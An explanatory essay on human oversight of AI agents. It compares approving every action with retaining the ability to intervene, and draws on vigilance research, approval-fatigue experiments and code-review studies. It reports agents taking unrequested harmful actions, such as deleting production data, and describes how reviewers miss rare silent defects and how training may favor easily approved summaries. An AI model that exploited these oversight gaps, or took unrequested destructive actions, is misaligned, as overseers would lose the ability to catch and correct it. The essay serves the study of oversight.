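# Whether the ability to intervene can replace continuous review in human oversight of AI

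## What is the difference between reviewing outputs and being able to intervene?

In human oversight, people supervise an automated system to catch its mistakes and limit the harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as supervision by one or more people who usually have the authority to change what the system does or the effects of what it does. Engineers have studied human oversight for decades in power stations, aircraft cockpits and remotely controlled vehicles, and lawmakers and companies now rely on it to guard against harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The person responsible for catching and correcting the system's mistakes is the *overseer*. Under *continuous review*, the overseer examines every output or action before or soon after it takes effect. With a *retained ability to intervene*, the overseer lets the system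 run but can stop, correct or override it at any time.

Reviewing outputs and being able to intervene can be very different, as a hypothetical case shows. A company has a coding agent tidy up the code for its online shop. (An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages.) Between one o'clock and five, the agent makes 200 changes. Change 137 removes a check on who may read customers' addresses. The check looks like a duplicate but isn't, and every automated test still passes without it. One programmer oversees the work, and she can do so in four ways.

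She can approve each action before the agent carries it out, by answering 200 requests called *permission prompts*. At a minute each, this takes three hours and twenty minutes. The agent does nothing without her approval, but change 137 looks much like the 199 harmless ones.

She can turn on *auto-approve*, a setting that lets the agent act without her approval, and watch the changes as they scroll past. She catches change 137 if she is looking at that moment and understands what it means. By then the agent has already made the change, though she can still reverse it.

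At five o'clock she can pick 20 of the 200 changes at random and read them closely. The chance that change 137 is among them is one in ten.

Or she can wait for an alarm, doing other work until a test fails, a security scanner reports a problem or the agent asks her something. Change 137 passes the tests, so it goes through unless another alarm happens to cover access rules.

Approving each action is continuous review, and sampling is partial review. Watching and waiting for an alarm both rely on the ability to intervene. The programmer has the same stop key in all four arrangements, but they differ in what brings change 137 to her attention and in whether the change waits for her decision. The agent's skill does not determine which arrangement to use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before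 every step, or let a mediocre one run alone on a simple task.

### Supervisory control, "in the loop" and "on the loop"

In *supervisory control*, a machine does the work while a person sets goals, monitors and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed this arrangement for underwater vehicles with remotely controlled arms and sensors. Someone who steers such an arm by hand makes every movement, whereas a supervisor gives an instruction, lets the computer carry it out for a while, and takes back the controls when something goes wrong.

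Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring the automatic action, intervening, and learning from the result. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies this list to AI agents. The programmer plans and teaches when she writes the agent's instructions, monitors and intervenes while it works, and learns when she reads the outcome and rewrites her instructions for next time.

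*Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) gives an early account of why the supervisor's job is hard. The supervisor may have little to do for long periods except observe, but must still take in enough about the system to act well in an emergency. Moray thought detecting failures was perhaps the central task, because the machine does the controlling in normal conditions. The supervisor therefore ordinarily scans many readings to check that each is within its limits. Checking against limits fits AI agents rather badly. A plant operator knows the permitted range of every dial, but nobody can give the programmer such a range for change 137, so she has to work out what the change means.

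Writers on AI more often say that a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) draws the distinction most clearly. A person in the loop is a necessary link in the chain that leads to a decision. A person on the loop is outside the chain and can control it, but it otherwise runs by itself. The same person can be both. A driver whose car asks for confirmation before changing lanes is in the loop for lane changes, and on the loop for the route if the car picks it and the driver can overrule it. When the same car brakes in an emergency, the driver is neither in nor on the loop, because the braking is over before anyone could correct it.

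Definitions of "human on the loop" vary, however. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes the human on the loop as a supervisor who monitors and intervenes as needed. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) adds that the supervisor steps in on their own judgment, never at the system's request. Under that definition, a programmer who waits for an alarm is not on the loop. The difference matters because an arrangement that depends on alarms fails for different reasons than one that depends on a person's attention.

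A few further terms recur throughout, most of them from the psychology of automation:

- *Trigger*: whatever tells the overseer that it is time to intervene, such as an alarm, a question from the system or something the overseer notices.
- *Takeover*: the change from letting the system act to acting oneself.
- *Situation awareness*: knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to come next.
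- *Vigilance decrement*: the fall in detection of rare signals as time spent watching for them goes on.
- *Automation complacency*: monitoring an automated system less than one should, so that one misses its failures or notices them late.
- *Automation bias*: using a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing evidence oneself.

### Two positions

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic concludes that effective oversight does not require people to approve every action, but does require "being in a position to intervene when it matters". The paper draws on millions of interactions between people and agents, and its main findings about oversight come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often than new users did, and they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic advises against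 rules that would make people approve everything an agent does, arguing that such rules add friction without necessarily adding safety.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and answering 200 prompts in an afternoon is tedious but feasible. Some recent writing is therefore too general in calling such approval impossible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it impossible by construction for an agent that plans and acts across a long task, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it becomes impossible as chains of actions grow. Two other objections to approving everything are stronger. Baum and colleagues observe that a person who delegates work and then rules on every step has not really delegated it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that an approval gate provides no oversight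 at all if people pass it as a matter of routine.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are much more pessimistic about the overseer, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent will meet situations that no test before release covered, so somebody has to judge its actions while it works. That person receives plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, along with repeated permission prompts, and after enough prompts stops reading them closely. The overseer then relies on quick cues, treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assuming that code which passes its tests is correct, which is the assumption that lets change 137 through. The overseer also does less of the underlying work and loses practice at it, a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

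Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success when they train the next version of the agent, a tired overseer's quick approval counts as much as a careful one. Training may then favor confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without careful review, and these weaken scrutiny further.

One objection to this argument is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorize in the middle of a plan already in motion. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but answer that evaluating explanations takes the same judgment that heavy use of agents weakens,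 and that people may trust an agent too much because it explains itself. A third objection is that better-behaved AI will make vigilant oversight unnecessary, to which they reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would take. These replies are reasonable, but the evidence specific to agents is recent and consists largely of self-reports and early studies, so much of the case rests on what happened to people who supervised older machines.

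Neither side defends approving every action. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting all its changes for review, and that developers reserve the user's attention for decisions that need human judgment. The two sides disagree mainly about whether, after months of letting the agent run, a person with the power to intervene will still be able to use it well.

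Anthropic's data record how often people interrupted and, roughly, why, but not how many harmful actions those people missed. Anthropic reads the rising rate of interruption as a sign of active monitoring, but notes in a footnote that experienced users may instead be taking on harder tasks that naturally need more human input. It also cautions there that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. Anthropic expects that the shift away from approvals may come more slowly or look different where checking an output takes the same expertise as producing it.

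### Three readings of "a position to intervene"

Anthropic's phrase can bear at least three meanings, and the case for giving up continuous review differs with each.

The weakest form of intervention is a bare power to stop, where the overseer has a working control and the authority to use it. The programmer has this power even while she is at lunch, because it doesn't require her to watch the system or the system to alert her. But it doesn't help with change 137, because she gets no signal that there is anything to stop.

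A more demanding reading requires both the power to intervene and a trigger that calls the overseer back when it matters, so that she can look away the rest of the time. The trigger might be a failed test, a question from the agent, or a rule she wrote beforehand. Baum and colleagues develop the last idea with the example of an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Reviewing every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while looking only at overall patterns would reveal harm too late and in too little detail. They propose that she set out in advance the rules, values and "escalation conditions" under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. For the shop's program, one such condition could be that the agent must ask before touching anything that controls access to customer data. An agent that obeyed this rule would have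 asked about change 137. But the rule helps only if somebody thinks of it beforehand and the agent recognizes the cases it covers.

On the most demanding reading, the overseer must have the power to intervene and also watch the work as it happens, stepping in when she notices a problem. She can catch problems that no rule covers. But watching takes up most of the time that removing approval prompts was meant to save, and it exposes her to the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during prolonged monitoring. The main advantage over approving each action is that the agent keeps working while she thinks.

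Anthropic's text asks for much more than the power to intervene. Anthropic infers "some form of active monitoring" from the way experienced users interrupt. It tells product developers to give users "trustworthy visibility" into what agents are doing and simple ways to redirect them, and it proposes that regulators ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. It also recommends training models to stop and ask when they are uncertain, which builds a trigger for intervention into the agent, but concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A second Anthropic document, *Trustworthy agents* (April 2026), describes a kind of review at the level of the plan, in which Claude Code users review and edit the agent's whole plan before work starts and can still intervene at any point. A company that cited Anthropic to justify providing only a stop button would therefore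 be misreading it.

Fieldwork suggests the same. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes between shaping an agent's task and permissions beforehand, monitoring its work in real time, and auditing that work afterwards. It finds that each is necessary but limited.

### What an intervention needs

For the programmer to stop change 137 without having reviewed every change, six things must happen, roughly in this order. A trigger must single out the change. She must notice the trigger. She must understand it, which here means seeing that the check was not a duplicate. She must decide correctly, without dismissing the problem or needlessly shutting down an afternoon's good work. She must act before the new version of the shop goes live. Finally, her action must work, which means that reversing the change restores the check and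 that nobody has copied the addresses in the meantime. For someone who watches the agent continuously, the trigger and noticing it are the same event.

Whether an agent asks before or after it acts matters most when the action can't be undone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person receives a notification but has no control.

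*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar list from a different starting point. It describes oversight as a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and names five preconditions for oversight to work. The relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances.

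Sterz and colleagues start instead from the person. On their account an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

*Causal power* is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only observe lacks it, and so does someone with only a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work. An unattractive option, such as one that would halt a whole production line, still counts as real.

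*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what to do and when to do it. How much is enough depends on the risk, and the knowledge need not be perfect.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through. The standard example of lacking it is a person who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. An overseer can act quickly and still have self-control, as when someone hits the stop button by reflex because a factory robot is about to injure a worker.

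*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests at stake. A racist who supervises a university's admissions system could have the other three and use them to make its results worse.

These conditions line up with the six steps only roughly:

| Step | What could go wrong in the shop's program | Conditions of Sterz and colleagues most at stake |
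|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No test or rule covers access checks | Epistemic access |
| Noticing | The alert sits unread among forty others | Epistemic access, self-control |
| Understanding | The removed check looks like a duplicate | Epistemic access |
| Deciding rightly | Stopping would mean missing a deadline | Fitting intentions, epistemic access |
| Acting in time | The new version goes live first | Self-control, causal power |
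| Effect | The reversal fails, or someone has already copied the addresses | Causal power |

The four conditions can obscure the need for a trigger, because they describe an overseer's state at a given moment and treat the trigger as part of epistemic access. The sequence of steps makes that need clear, since a well-trained, well-meaning person with a good display may still have nothing to prompt her. However, the steps cover little about motive. An overseer who sees and understands the problem may prefer not to act because everyone is waiting for the release.

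Sterz and colleagues also connect effectiveness with blame. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. On this view, a programmer who had a stop key but no way of learning about change 137 was neither effective nor morally responsible for failing to prevent it. An employer who gives someone only the power to stop a system therefore hasn't made that person morally responsible for the result.

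### The steps in numbers

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the trigger. All the figures here are illustrative, and none comes from a measurement. Assume that the stop control always works once the overseer uses it, which leaves five uncertain steps: the trigger, noticing, understanding, deciding and acting in time. If each succeeds 90% of the time, and success at one step makes success at the others neither more nor less likely, all five succeed together with probability

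0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

Even if five steps each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, at least one will fail about two times in five. If the stop control also works only 90% of the time, the chance that everything works drops from 59% to 53%.

If the agent takes 10 harmful actions, reviewers who examine everything but catch only 15% of what is harmful stop 1.5 of them on average. The overseer who relies on the five steps stops 5.9, so on these numbers the ability to intervene is far better than continuous review. But if the trigger fires for only 20% of harmful actions and the other four steps stay the same, the probability of stopping a harmful action falls to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.13. The overseer then stops 1.3 of the 10 on average, slightly fewer than the reviewers. The two arrangements stop the same number on average when the trigger fires for about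 23% of harmful actions.

The overseer's 90% chance of noticing a harmful action is much higher than the reviewers' because it assumes that a trigger brings up few cases and the overseer looks at each with fresh attention, while reviewers see everything and miss the harmful action among the harmless ones. If the alarm also went off for hundreds of harmless changes, the overseer would have the same problem as the reviewers. If noticing then fell to 50%, and the trigger and the remaining steps stayed at 90%, the overseer would stop 3.3 of the 10.

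The steps may also not be independent. Multiplying the rates is exact if each 90% is the success rate in cases where the earlier steps succeeded, but separate experiments seldom measure that. A tired overseer is likely to do badly at noticing, understanding and deciding all at once. For given success rates, this raises the combined figure because the failures fall on the same occasions. The chain would succeed 90% of the time if all five steps always failed together, but only 50% of the time if no two ever did. The overseer in the favorable example therefore stops between 5 and 9 of the 10 harmful actions, or 5.9 if the steps are independent.

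Dependence between harmful actions does not change the average number that the overseer stops, but it changes how much that number varies. If all 10 actions are of a kind that the alarm does not cover, the overseer stops none of them, however well the alarm performs on other kinds.

The range is much narrower with the weak trigger. A chain of steps cannot succeed more often than its least reliable step, so if the trigger fires for one harmful action in five, the overseer can stop at most 2 of the 10 harmful actions on average, even if she notices every alert, judges each one correctly and always acts in time.

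## How many errors do people catch when they review everything?

The reviewers in the arithmetic above caught 15% of harmful actions. In experiments, people who checked every item have caught from about 5% to more than 90% of what they were looking for. The rate depended largely on how rare the errors were, how long the reviewers had been checking, and how much time and skill they applied. Oversight that relies on intervention therefore has to catch far fewer errors to match continuous review at the low end of that range than at the high end.

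### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem because the observers were well trained and motivated. Mackworth published his results in 1948. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the "clock test" that Mackworth designed. A pointer moved around a blank white face by the same distance every second, except that 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, it skipped a step. Participants only had to report the skips. They missed more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed lower for the rest of the session,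 but a half-hour break restored it completely.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a moderate fall in detection of about 10% in the first half hour, with a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour watch. Many later experiments found the same vigilance decrement in other tasks. It was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. If approving code changes works the same way, a programmer who reviews them all afternoon would be at her worst within about 35 minutes.

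Mackworth also tried to make people more alert. After an hour, some participants received a telephone message encouraging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Others watched a second display and learned beforehand that signals would be more frequent when an aircraft entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count the telephone call as an interruption, like a rest break. On their reading of Mackworth, interruptions and feedback on results could reduce or remove the decrement, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A company that responds to missed errors by telling its reviewers to concentrate will probably see little improvement.

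Psychologists still disagree about why detection falls. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two explanations. Observers may become less sensitive, so they are worse at telling signals from non-signals, or they may adopt a stricter criterion, so they need stronger evidence before they report a signal. Klein and Feltmate discuss a third possibility, that observers stop paying attention for part of the watch, but this is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two.

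A strict criterion can be quite rational. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best criterion, written β:

β = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The observer should report a signal only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear with a signal as with noise alone. The programmer has 199 harmless changes and one harmful one, so the first fraction is 199. If she has as much to lose from a needless objection as from a missed error, the second fraction is 1, and she should object only to a change whose appearance is at least 199 times as likely for a harmful change as for a harmless one. The removal of what looks like a duplicate check is much weaker evidence than that. For β to fall to 1, getting the harmful change right would have to matter 199 times as much as getting a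 harmless one right. It may well matter that much when customers' addresses are at stake. But a needless objection causes an immediate delay, while she may never hear about an error she missed.

It is uncertain how far the vigilance decrement extends to work like reading code. A report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, noted that the evidence for it came almost entirely from simple tasks, and that one early critic had never found it in close simulations of sonar and radar search. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 signal sources for several hours with little or no decrement, though they still missed signals. Someone reviewing complex work may therefore detect errors poorly from the start, even if their performance doesn't decline over time.

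People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long and can look at each picture for as long as they like. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) simulated baggage screening by having volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, volunteers missed 10% of tools that appeared in half the pictures and 31% of those that appeared in one picture in fifty.

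Fleck and Mitroff also let a second group press a key to reverse their previous answer. That group missed only 10% of the rare tools. Many of the first group's misses had been slips of the hand, made by people who had fallen into a rhythm of answering "absent" and saw the tool a moment too late. The same may happen to someone approving one prompt after another. If so, a delay of a few seconds between the approval and the agent's action, with a key to cancel the approval, would let the person correct some of these errors with little extra effort.

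Slips of this kind are less likely to explain the errors of experts who work slowly. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers accounted for what they miss. Rarity still seems to affect them. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 specialists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the cases had cancer. The specialists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their laboratory readings, but one would expect that to make them less careful and so miss more cancers.

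The rarer a target is, the more likely people are to miss it. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports data from a mobile game about airport screening. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If an agent does something harmful once in a thousand actions, those actions would be as rare as the items in the second group. So as an agent improves, its reviewer is likely to catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes.

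Researchers have had little success in counteracting the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, but the bursts also produced more false alarms. Gawron adds that two people who watch together can both lapse, citing midair collisions in which the pilot and the air traffic controller were both at fault. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in 2026, still describes the effect as stubborn. It may not be universal, though. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found the effect when searchers were told after each trial whether they had been right, but not reliably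 without that feedback. But Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers received no such feedback and still showed the effect clearly.

### An experiment with permission prompts

The closest test of how well the programmer would review her 200 permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

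The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, which checks the agent's actions in place of the user in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, so 110 got past both. People stopped about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too, although six cases are too few to be sure. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total blocked from 937 with the classifier alone to 943.

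Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in auto mode by default. The company commissioned the study and built the classifier that did so well in it. With more than a thousand testers, chance could account for only about two percentage points either way, so the more serious doubt is whether the testers behaved as working programmers would. They had no project of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas change 137 looks harmless. Those two differences probably raised the catch rate, so we can't tell from this experiment alone whether working programmers would catch more or less than 13.6%.

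The fall from 17% to 5% fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. The relative drop is about 70%, far steeper than any in Mackworth's clock test, so tiredness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People who see 50 harmless prompts also learn to expect the next one to be harmless. And testers who had already answered 50 prompts when the dangerous one appeared may have been faster and less careful to begin with. Anthropic's article does not report how many testers were in each group, or whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized.

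### What approval rates can and cannot show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's August article, and 93% according to its March article. Anthropic infers that many people approve by reflex. The experiment makes that plausible, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. A perfect reviewer of the shop's 200 changes would approve 199 of them, or 99.5%. A reviewer who refused six at random would approve 97% and almost certainly miss change 137. Judging a reviewer requires knowing how many of the harmful actions they approved, which the approval rate doesn't measure.

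Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This is good evidence that people read the plans and have opinions about them, but weaker evidence that they would find a hidden danger, since they also reject plans because they prefer another design or have thought of something they forgot to ask for. There is much less to disagree with in a single shell command.

Many users had also stopped reviewing every action before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. If users' rules mostly exempt routine commands, the remaining prompts should be for more questionable ones, which makes a 97% approval rate a little more worrying.

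Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. The AI agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real projects. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The sample includes only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm, so the figures do not give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

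### Reviewing a finished piece of work

Permission prompts cover one action at a time, often in the middle of a task. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied something closer to ordinary code review. Thirty-six programmers each had a coding agent write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had an error that made the automated checks fail and a comment pointing to the problem, and one had a *silent defect*, which violated a requirement but passed the checks, much as change 137 does. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and edit the result, and they moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied. They were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

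Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had failed a task without knowing it, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Part of the improvement probably came from expecting errors, as the research on rare targets would predict, and part may have come from practice. The defects also varied widely in difficulty. Participants resolved one of them 8% of the time and another 75%.

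These rates are much better than 13.6%, though the two studies measured different things. One function in three had a silent defect. Such defects are presumably rarer in real work, so the same people might well miss more of them there. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a serious one more.

Participants did some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 23 tasks this checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognized what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the code in 26. Two more defects were fixed in other ways. In most of the failures, participants had not checked for the relevant problem,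 so they had no evidence of the defect to interpret.

One of the tasks shows the difference between approving work and evaluating it. The agent's code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds. The supplied example gave the right answer with or without the defect, so a participant who reran it learned nothing. A participant who tried a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero, as it should have been. Evaluating an action means looking for evidence that would be different if the action were wrong. Approval only lets the action go ahead, and a person can spend several minutes on it before approving it without having looked for such evidence. The programmer can evaluate change 137 by logging in as someone who should not see customers' addresses and trying to open them, but not by rerunning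 the shop's tests.

Participants could not tell from their own confidence whether they had succeeded. They missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they handed in their work with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they were sure would therefore have identified few of the failures. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with other ratings by the same person. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough when they caught the defect.

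Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference is partly a result of finding the defect. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing, 62% against 43%, which is consistent with more reading and thinking. But the study did not give some people more time than others, so it cannot show how much a longer review would help.

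More skilled programmers also resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people resolved.

The most striking results, and the least certain, concern the order of the tasks. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all the tasks, participants did about equally well before seeing a visible failure (39%) and after (40%). If the effect is real, a failure makes people more alert for the next task but hardly any longer, which would fit psychologists' findings on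 automation complacency.

### What kind of review works

These results give a rough catch rate that oversight based on intervention has to match. As calculated earlier, if each of the four steps after the trigger works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed about 66% of the time. To match the reviewers, the trigger would have to fire for a share of harmful actions equal to their catch rate divided by 66%.

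| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Share a trigger must cover to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | about 5% | 8% |
| All testers (Anthropic) | 13.6% | 21% |
| Programmers, first round (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 28% | 42% |
| Programmers, second round (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 51% | 78% |
| Radiologists in their normal work (Evans and colleagues) | 70% | more than 100% |

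The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but even a poor alarm does better than a person who has already answered 50 prompts. No alarm, however good, would let an overseer who only intervenes do as well as the radiologists, because too much would go wrong after it sounded. Whether the ability to intervene can replace continuous review therefore depends heavily on which kind of continuous review it is compared with.

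The better results came from people who judged a whole piece of work, had the skill to judge it and could take their time. This supports asking for fewer, larger decisions, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and so does the rejection rate for plans. The support is indirect, because none of these experiments compared many small approvals with a few large ones on the same work. Errors can also be easier to miss in larger decisions. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* judged complete functions and still missed most of the silent defects, and a plan that reads "remove duplicate checks" would look reasonable to the shop's programmer.

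Evaluation also takes far longer than approval. If each evaluation took 10.8 minutes, the time participants spent when they resolved a silent defect, the programmer could evaluate only about 18 changes in the time her 200 approvals take. Evaluating all 200 would take her 36 hours. If she picked the 18 at random, they would include change 137 about 9% of the time, and at the second-round success rate she would catch it in roughly half of those cases. Her overall chance of catching it would be about 5%, worse than the 13.6% that the testers managed by answering every prompt. On these borrowed figures, careful evaluation beats approving everything only if she has better than about a one-in-four chance of picking the change that matters. One way to choose is to follow Anthropic's recommendation that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode on. Change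 137 would qualify, but only if someone recognized that a line that looks like a duplicate controls who can read customers' addresses.

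## What happens to checking as trust in a system grows?

Someone who must approve every action at least has to respond to each one. An overseer who only has the ability to intervene can look away at any time, and the longer the system runs without trouble, the more reason she has to look away. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have measured how many failures people in that position notice, and the number depends a lot on whether they have other tasks.

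### Missed failures in the laboratory

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a simplified flight simulation. In the first experiment, participants kept a drifting marker on target and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to catch.

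The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught, stayed constant for some participants, at about 88% or about 56%, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability noticed 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while those with varying reliability noticed 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, the gauges were the only task, and people noticed nearly all the missed malfunctions whether or not reliability varied.

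The difference in watchfulness outweighed the advantage of a better machine. If the 33% applies to the people whose routine caught 88% of malfunctions, those people, who also had other work to do, added only about four percentage points, bringing the total to about 92%. Where reliability varied, the routine caught only 72% on average, but the more watchful participants raised the total to about 95%. Making software erratic for this reason would still be silly, since a routine that caught 99% would beat both totals even if nobody watched it.

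Varying reliability probably kept people alert because the system failed repeatedly in every other ten-minute period. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught more silent defects right after a visible failure, perhaps because the failure had made them more alert too.

The shop's coding agent goes wrong far less often than the engine routine did. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) studied a closer case, in which the automation failed only once. When people also had other tasks, fewer noticed the failure if it came late in a half-hour session than if it came early.

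Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, also tested whether people would notice a single failure, this time over three sessions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system. They also monitored displays less well when the displays took more thought to read, which suggests that people would have similar trouble monitoring changes to code.

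People overlook some kinds of failure more than others. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 participants supervised several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Sometimes the automation raised a false alarm, and sometimes it missed a real problem. Participants overlooked the misses about 2.5 times as often as the false alarms, and they were worse at detecting failures when their workload was high. A false alarm gives people something to look at, but after a miss such as Change 137, where no test fails, the display seems normal.

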